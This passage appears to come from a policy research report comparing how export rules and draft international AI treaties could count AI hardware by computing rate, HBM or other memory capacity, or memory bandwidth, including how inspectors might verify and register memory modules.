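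Applicants must report one capacity figure, the amount of "copackaged" DRAM. This would include HBM but not the LPDDR5X on an Intel card, which comes in separate packages. It is less clear whether it would include Grace's memory, which Nvidia calls "co-packaged" even though it also sits in separate packages on a board. The Bureau's notes don't define how to count capacity.

#### Checking the figures

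Before shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch to confirm the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and copackaged DRAM capacity. An outside inspector can therefore test bandwidth on a finished chip without knowing how the manufacturer built the memory.

The rule also caps the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at half the total shipped to customers in the United States. The cap counts only computing power, but because it applies to each product separately, a cap on units or HBM would have the same effect. If one cap covered several different models, TPP would be a poor guide to memory.

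The US government used the same pair of measurements for a tariff that month. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a 25% tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a total DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and to a second group with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100. The H200, which has 4,800 GB/s, fits the first group, and the MI325X appears to fit the second.

The newest US chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and extends licence requirements to five more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists no new memory threshold among its main changes.

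### The draft treaty from MIRI

MIRI's draft would place large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any group with more than 16 H100-equivalents, each equal to a TPP of 15,840, for a total of 253,440. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit, as would a single GB200 NVL72.

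The draft has no threshold for the capacity or bandwidth of memory. As a result, clusters just below the limit could have very different amounts:

| Cluster | TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s with 80 GB each | 253,440 | 1.3 TB of HBM |
| 24 Intel D-series cards with 480 GB each | 249,600 | 11.5 TB of LPDDR5X |

With nine times the memory capacity, the Intel cluster could hold much larger models, but it couldn't train them any faster because it would have slightly less computing power. That fits MIRI's aim of limiting how much computing goes into a model.

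The draft defines AI chips by their purpose and includes hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. Accelerators from Intel and Qualcomm therefore count as AI chips even though they don't use HBM. A separate category, "AI hardware", covers all computer hardware for training and running AI, such as AI chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. The examples don't include memory, but the definition is broad enough to cover SOCAMM2 modules in an AI server.

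#### Where HBM comes in

The notes that accompany the draft describe current AI chips as identifiable by their large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, among other features. The notes also suggest that monitoring could start with HBM production, processor die manufacture, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, partly because few companies make HBM.

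MIRI would use HBM to recognize AI chips and track their production, but the legal limit would depend on computing power. According to the notes, this description of AI chips is a snapshot, and designs are expected to change. Intel's card already lacks HBM, though an inspector could still recognize it by its matrix-multiplication circuits.

US officials have used HBM in a similar way since October 2023. If a customer orders a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the manufacturer must treat the order as a "red flag" and check whether the chip needs a licence. This test proved too narrow. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reported that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the controlled level of performance. It also warned that a customer could order a chip from one company and have another package it into a more powerful product.

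### Defining "stacked" memory

To monitor HBM production, inspectors at the factory would need a test that distinguishes HBM from other memory by examining the memory alone. They couldn't rely on its position beside a processor, because another company usually adds the processor later.

Requiring vertical connections through the silicon would exclude most phone memory, but two products from 2026 show why this is not enough.

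Micron's 512 GB DDR5 module for ordinary servers also has through-silicon vias (TSVs). Micron suggests using it for work such as databases and simulations as well as AI. Evertiq reports that a server with two CPUs could hold 24 of these modules, or 12 TB. If a treaty counted all DRAM with TSVs, that server's countable memory would be more than half the amount of HBM in a Vera Rubin NVL72.

A definition of HBM based on its usual packaging would miss SPHBM4, a variant with HBM4's bandwidth but simpler packaging. JEDEC published the standard, JESD330-4, in July 2026. Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, reports that SPHBM4 doesn't need the advanced packaging used for HBM4. Inspectors who watched only advanced packaging plants could therefore miss it. JEDEC says the connection to the processor can also be longer, which may leave room for more stacks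 around each processor, and so for more memory than the edges of an AI chip's die allow with HBM4.

The US bandwidth test correctly places SPHBM4 above its threshold of 2 GB/s per mm² and the Micron module below it. SPHBM4 would fall below the threshold only if its package were larger than 1,024 mm², about eight times the area of an HBM die. The Micron module delivers 73.6 GB/s in total, so it would exceed the threshold only if all its memory packages together fit into 37 mm².

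#### Capacity per area and the number of vias

The Bureau has two other tests that apply to stacked memory. They determine which DRAM factories count as advanced and therefore face tighter limits on the equipment and American help they can get. Before December 2024, the Bureau judged factories by the size of the features on their chips. It changed the test because a factory could raise capacity by stacking dies without shrinking those features.

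The December 2024 version covered DRAM with more than 0.288 gigabits per mm² or with very small memory cells. The Bureau had taken these thresholds from a theoretical industry model, and they missed some of the DRAM it wanted to control. In January 2025, the Bureau lowered the density threshold to 0.20 gigabits per mm², raised the maximum cell size and added a test for more than 3,000 TSVs per die.

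Capacity per area is a poor way to identify HBM because LPDDR5X packages also exceed the lower threshold. Micron's 64 GB LPDDR5X package holds 512 gigabits, so it would have to cover 2,560 mm², twice the area of the SOCAMM2 module, to fall to that threshold. The phone package with eight 16 Gb dies would have to cover 640 mm². Including such memory makes sense if the aim is to restrict advanced DRAM factories, but not if it is to count memory for AI.

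The number of through-silicon vias (TSVs) is more useful. A Samsung HBM2 die from 2016 had over 5,000, more than 36 times as many as a DDR4 die with TSVs, so the DDR4 die had roughly 140. Micron hasn't published the number for its new module, but DDR5 has few data pins, so its dies probably have far fewer than 3,000. SPHBM4 uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4, so the result would be the same for both.

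| Test | HBM4 | SPHBM4 | LPDDR5X server package | Micron's 512 GB DDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TSVs between dies | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| More than 0.20 gigabits per mm² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 3,000 TSVs per die | Very probably | Very probably | No, if wired at the edges | Probably no |
| More than 2 GB/s per mm² | Yes | Yes | No | No |

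Bandwidth is easier to verify than the number of TSVs. An inspector can measure the size of a package and test its speed, but the vias are inside the stack. Counting them would require the manufacturer's design files, detailed X-ray images or a sample to cut open.

Qualcomm's planned AI250, which does some computing inside the memory packages, would be a harder case for the bandwidth test. The US definition refers to the bandwidth "of the package or stack". If that means only data going in and out, the AI250's memory could be below the threshold despite its very high internal bandwidth, but if internal traffic counts, it would probably be above. The Bureau could also decide that the package is mainly a processor, in which case the HBM control wouldn't apply and the Bureau would look at its TPP.

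## What a treaty that counts only HBM would see and miss

No published draft treaty counts only HBM, but two proposals would limit memory as well as computing rate. The version of MIRI's draft described above, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory limit. Another version, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also covers any cluster with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. If LPDDR5X counts as accelerator memory, the 24 Intel cards in the earlier example have 11.5 TB, nine times this limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues for similar limits on both computing rate and memory, with memory measured in gigabytes of HBM.

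A treaty that dropped the computing limit and kept the HBM limit would require operators to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of HBM. Inspectors would record only the cluster's HBM capacity. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of such a treaty, so the results for the four cases are inferences from manufacturers' specifications.

### Four cases

| System | HBM | LPDDR5X | Noticed? | Does the count reflect training? | Does it reflect inference? | Can the memory change later? |
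|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 17.3 TB | Yes | Roughly | Partly | No, except by replacing boards |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 192 GB modules | 20.7 TB | 54 TB | Yes | Roughly | Partly | LPDDR5X can |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 96 GB modules | 20.7 TB | 27 TB | Yes | Roughly | Partly | LPDDR5X can |
| Vera CPU Rack | None | 200–400 TB | No | Misses a supporting role | No | Yes |
| Qualcomm AI200 rack | None | 43 TB | No | Unknown | No | Qualcomm doesn't say |

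An NVL72 rack has 16 times the HBM limit, so inspectors would notice it. But the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks have the same HBM capacity, though Vera Rubin's HBM is 2.4 times as fast. An operator could replace every GB300 rack with a Vera Rubin rack without changing the inspectors' HBM total.

The limit would also allow more computing power than its designers intended. Four Rubin GPUs have 1,152 GB of HBM, just under the limit, but their combined TPP equals that of 35 H100s. MIRI's draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Running at half their peak 8-bit rate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that total, and the four Rubins would need 11 months.

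Halving a Vera Rubin rack's LPDDR5X doesn't change its HBM count. That is about right for training a new model, because a rack's computing power is a much tighter limit than its memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, and leaving aside activations, a model with 1.3 trillion parameters would fill the rack's HBM. Offloading to LPDDR5X raises the maximum to 3 trillion parameters with 27 TB and 4.7 trillion with 54 TB. But at 20 tokens per parameter, one rack would need about ten years to train the 1.3-trillion-parameter model and about 130 years to train the largest.

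Adapting an existing model takes far less computation, so memory matters more. Training the 4.7-trillion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens would take little more than an hour of computation on the same rack. If the rack's LPDDR5X were halved from 54 TB to 27 TB, the model and its training data would no longer fit. The memory would also hold the KV caches of only about 165 paused conversations instead of 330, at 164 GB each, as in Micron's test with very long contexts.

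The Vera CPU Rack would not appear in the count. NVIDIA lists six 128-bit vector units per core, with support for 8-bit numbers. At an assumed 3 GHz, the rack's 22,528 cores could therefore do about 13 petaflops, roughly 1% of an NVL72's rate. Its TPP would be about that of seven H100s. Omitting the rack would have little effect on an estimate of the arithmetic available for training, but it would understate the rack's importance to reinforcement learning, where GPUs may have to wait for CPUs to test the model's work.

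A rack of 256 Vera CPUs could also run language models. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 685 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so one CPU with 768 GB of memory could hold it. The CPU would read about 37 GB per token, so its 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth would allow up to 32 tokens per second for one user.

The AI200 rack is a more serious omission because Qualcomm built it to run large models. It has twice as much memory as a GB300 NVL72 rack has HBM, and 72% of that rack's HBM bandwidth. Qualcomm says it can run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Inspectors might find a large site by other means, such as satellite images, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts. At 140 kilowatts each, about 70 AI200 racks would stay under that limit, with 3,000 TB of LPDDR5X and no HBM.

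It is less clear whether anyone could train on those racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that some inference chips would be hard to use for training because they lack operations needed to calculate gradients. But a skilled developer might approximate those operations or run them on other chips, so a treaty can't safely assume that a chip sold for inference will never be used for training.

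### The case for counting only HBM

The best published arguments for monitoring HBM are that it is hard to avoid. AI Frontiers says that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and that chips with older HBM are inferior however fast their processors are. Companies presumably wouldn't pay so much for HBM if cheaper memory worked as well. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a few companies also dominate other production steps, such as advanced packaging, and expect this to make it feasible to monitor production. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

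None of these sources recommends counting only HBM, but an advocate could use their arguments to support it. Inspectors who counted only HBM would have few factories to visit and would not need to monitor the phone industry. They would also lose little by ignoring the LPDDR5X in an NVL72, which supplies only 2 to 3% of that system's memory bandwidth.

*MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of formulas for predicting the performance of AI systems, calculates that an H100 must do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers for each byte it reads from HBM to avoid waiting for data. A Rubin GPU working with 8-bit numbers must do about 910 operations per byte from HBM, but about 39,000 per byte from Vera's LPDDR5X, so the LPDDR5X can't replace HBM for the main calculations.

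This argument is strong for the training systems that companies use today, but weaker as a prediction of what they would use under the treaty, because they chose HBM when nobody was counting it. If HBM led to inspections and LPDDR5X didn't, some developers would accept slower or more expensive training to avoid inspection. A data center with 10,000 Intel D-series cards would have the TPP of about 6,600 H100s but no HBM.

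HBM has also proved hard to track, even though few factories make it. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million Samsung HBM stacks before the US controls took effect, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. An inspector who began counting at the factory after that would miss those stacks. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Inspectors would need to follow the stacks into finished systems and search for existing stockpiles.

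HBM capacity can also change while computing rate stays the same. The Hopper GPU in a GH200 comes with 96 or 144 GB of HBM and has the same TPP either way. TrendForce reports that several cloud companies are considering less HBM for their next in-house AI chips, as Nvidia is for Rubin Ultra. If they go ahead, an HBM count could fall while computing power rises.

### The case that HBM is too narrow

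*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* explains why a developer trying to evade a treaty would want a lot of memory at each site. The developer might divide a training run among many small clusters, each below the computing limit. If each cluster had little memory, the developer would have to either split the model across slow connections or train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. Chips with a lot of memory for their computing power, such as the 80 GB version of Nvidia's older A100, reduce both problems.

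The paper makes this argument about accelerators with HBM, but it applies at least as well to LPDDR5X. At 16 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s can hold an 80-billion-parameter model. The 24 Intel cards have slightly less computing power but can hold 720 billion parameters. A memory limit that counts only HBM would exempt the Intel cluster, even though the limit is meant to control memory capacity and the Intel cluster has nine times as much.

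Inference is a second reason to count memory other than HBM. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that generating text mainly requires a chip to store and move data, and that buyers of today's accelerators often pay for computing power they can't use. On this view, memory capacity and bandwidth are better measures of a text-generating system than its computing rate.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the training-compute thresholds it reviews place no obligations on inference. In its illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into a model might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts at each problem. A treaty aimed at such capabilities would have to cover machines like the AI200 rack, even if no one trains models on them.

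The argument is less persuasive for the LPDDR5X in a GPU server. Counting only HBM understates how much data a Rubin GPU can use, but the GPU reads LPDDR5X about 43 times more slowly than HBM. The understatement matters for adapting large models and storing KV caches, and much less for training new models or generating text for many users.

Adding LPDDR5X to the count wouldn't cover every chip without HBM, either. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes chips from Groq and Cerebras that rely on SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor. Groq's chip has a few hundred megabytes of it, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has tens of gigabytes. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* estimates that a 400 GB model would need about 1,700 Groq chips or nine Cerebras systems. Both types of chip would count as zero even if a treaty included every kind of DRAM.

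### The case for counting computing rate

Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents as their main unit because they consider operations per second the most relevant measure of an AI chip. They acknowledge that HBM is important in training but think it matters less. Most other proposals also use units based on operations. The thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss are for total operations, operations per second or TPP.

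A computing count gives sensible results for training in the four cases. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has the TPP of about 640 H100s, and halving its LPDDR5X doesn't change that. The CPU rack counts as about seven H100s, which seems fair for its arithmetic. The AI200 rack would count too, but inspectors would have to measure its computing rate because Qualcomm doesn't list one.

Inspectors could still get clues from memory. They could use HBM production to estimate how many accelerators to look for. SOCAMM2 shipments would be harder to interpret, because 2,048 modules could fill one CPU rack or seven NVL72 racks. But if an operator had bought thousands of modules and declared no servers, inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation.

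A computing count also has problems, because inspectors have to decide which chips to include. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US government had to revise its definition of an advanced AI chip after the first version proved inadequate. They also warn that future methods might let people combine consumer GPUs for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten leave CPUs and consumer GPUs out of their analysis and call for further research on whether these could be used to break an agreement. The Vera CPU Rack could therefore escape a computing count too, if a treaty covered only accelerators.

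Scher and colleagues use memory as a limit as well as a clue. Their 1,280 GB limit is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, and it covers some clusters that the computing limit would miss. For example, nine Hopper GPUs with 144 GB each exceed it, although the computing limit alone would allow 16. For training, the strongest approach seems to be a computing limit backed by a memory limit that covers all accelerators. Inference is harder to limit because a modest computing rate can be enough to serve a very large model.

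### Why adding LPDDR5X capacity doesn't solve the problem

If an HBM-only treaty were extended to count LPDDR5X capacity, inspectors would notice the AI200 rack and the CPU rack, but the combined total would mislead them about what a site can do.

When Nvidia halved the LPDDR5X in a Vera Rubin NVL72 in 2026, the rack's total memory fell by 36% but its computing rate stayed the same. An inspector who tracked memory capacity might have reported a large reduction in AI hardware just as Nvidia was preparing to ship more of it. TrendForce reports that cloud companies and server makers reduced their DDR5 modules in the first half of 2026, so a count that included DDR5 would have had the same problem.

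Counting total memory would also give far too much weight to CPU racks. A CPU rack with the maximum 400 TB of memory would count as much as five NVL72 racks with full memory, although it has about 1% of the computing rate of a single NVL72 rack. A treaty that capped total memory would encourage operators to give up CPUs and keep their GPUs.

Operators could change a system's total LPDDR5X capacity after an inspection. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 288 SOCAMM2 modules. Replacing 96 GB modules with 192 GB ones would add 27 TB, and the new modules, laid flat, would cover only about a third of a square metre. A technician would have to shut down the servers but would not need to replace any GPUs or boards. On Intel's accelerator, the capacity also depends on which company builds the card.

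Monitoring factories would be much harder for LPDDR than for HBM, because the same dies also go into phones. Diverting 1% of the LPDDR that Kim and Kim expect phones to use in 2027 would be enough to double the LPDDR5X in about 3,400 of the reduced NVL72 racks. Someone would have to package the diverted dies for servers, but inspectors could hardly track every phone chip to rule this out.

Counting LPDDR5X makes more sense when it is an accelerator's main memory, because its capacity then limits the size of model the chip can run at full speed. But three 480 GB Intel cards would exceed a 1,280 GB limit, and together they have the computing power of only two H100s. Scher and colleagues want a limit high enough not to affect ordinary people, but a small company with one server could easily own three such cards.

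### Counting bandwidth instead

The US rule of January 2026 uses another measure, the total bandwidth of the DRAM that a chip reads directly. Bandwidth follows computing rate much more closely than capacity does. The table uses 8-bit computing rates and each accelerator's own memory, excluding LPDDR5X attached to a CPU.

| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Trillion operations per second for each GB | Operations per byte of bandwidth |
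|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 25 | 590 |
| Hopper GPU in a GH200 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 14 | 400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 61 | 910 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 46 | 860 |
| Intel D-series, Intel's card | 160 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 8 | 870 |
| Intel D-series, largest partner card | 480 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 2.7 | 870 |

Across these chips, the ratio of computing rate to memory capacity varies by a factor of 22, while the ratio of computing rate to memory bandwidth varies by a factor of only 2.3. Designers have good reason to keep the second ratio in a narrow range, since a faster processor helps little if its memory is slow.

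A bandwidth limit equal to that of 16 H100s would be 53.6 TB/s. Under it, an operator could have two Rubin GPUs, with the TPP of 18 H100s, instead of the four that an HBM capacity limit would allow, or 35 Intel cards, equal to about 23 H100s. Both totals are much closer to the intended 16 than an HBM capacity limit would achieve.

Bandwidth also works better in the four cases. Halving the capacity of Vera's modules would not change it, and the AI200 rack would count for 414 TB/s. The CPU rack is still a problem. If a treaty included CPUs, the rack's 300 TB/s would make it equal to about 90 H100s, 13 times as many as its computing rate would. If the treaty counted only AI accelerators, the rack would again go uncounted.

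The limit would need regular revision. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Nvidia's 16-bit computing rate grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, a Blackwell GPU, while HBM bandwidth grew only fourfold. A fixed bandwidth limit would therefore have allowed almost twice as much computing power by the end of that period. Bandwidth can also change late in a product's development, as when Nvidia lowered Vera Rubin's by about an eighth in October.

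An operator could try to cheat by running the memory slowly during a test and speeding it up afterwards. Inspectors could guard against this by calculating bandwidth as the number of data pins multiplied by the highest rate the memory supports. The number of pins depends on the chip and its circuit board, so it is much harder to change than a software setting.

Memory that does its own calculations, such as the memory planned for Qualcomm's AI250, would be harder to cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Samsung has developed a version of LPDDR5X with processing circuits inside the memory. It has eight times the bandwidth of ordinary LPDDR5X and runs AI inference three times as fast. The treaty would not cover SRAM at all unless it limited SRAM bandwidth separately.

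### Recording each module

Inspectors could also keep a register of modules. When an operator declared a rack, the inspectors could record each module's maker, serial number and capacity from its SPD chip, then check for changes on later visits. Nvidia buys SOCAMM2 from several makers, so JEDEC's (2024) common data format would help. The register wouldn't cover soldered memory, such as that in GB300 racks.

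A dishonest owner could alter the SPD data. The chip that stores it is rewritable and normally write-protected, but someone with the right equipment could remove the protection or replace the chip. The owner could then change the serial number or copy one from a module already on the register. SPD data normally includes a checksum, but this guards only against accidental errors, since a forger can calculate a new one. An owner could also modify the server's firmware to give inspectors false readings without touching the chip.

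Falsifying a module's SPD data isn't enough to hide extra usable capacity, though. The server uses that data to set up its memory, so a 192 GB module identified as 96 GB would normally work as a 96 GB module. To use the rest, the operator would have to restore the correct data after each inspection or write firmware that ignored the false data.

Inspectors could catch much of this by removing modules and testing them in their own equipment. An ordinary memory test on the operator's server can prove that a module has at least the declared capacity, but altered firmware could hide anything above that. Tamper-evident seals on the sockets would help between visits, and memory makers could add a secret key to each module so that it could prove its identity by digital signature.

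Checking every module often would take too many people. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude the same about AI chips and their associated hardware in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and suggest inspecting everything once, then checking small portions after maintenance or at random. Noetra's planned data center would have 110,000 modules if each of its 13,750 Vera CPUs had eight. If the operator had swapped 1% of them, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it had swapped 10%, a check of 30 would have about the same chance. Swaps of less than 1% would hardly matter, since doubling the capacity of 1% of the modules adds only 1% to the total.

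Repairs would also create routine work. At the failure rate assumed earlier, one die in 10,000 each year, Noetra's operator would legitimately replace about 700 modules a year. Inspectors would have to update the register each time and check that the old modules hadn't gone to an undeclared site.

A register of SOCAMM2 modules could help inspectors find undeclared sites, though it can't show how much computing a site does. Memory makers could report the serial number of every module they ship, and inspectors could compare these with the modules at declared sites. If 288 were missing, they might be in a warehouse, in ordinary servers or in a hidden rack with 72 GPUs.
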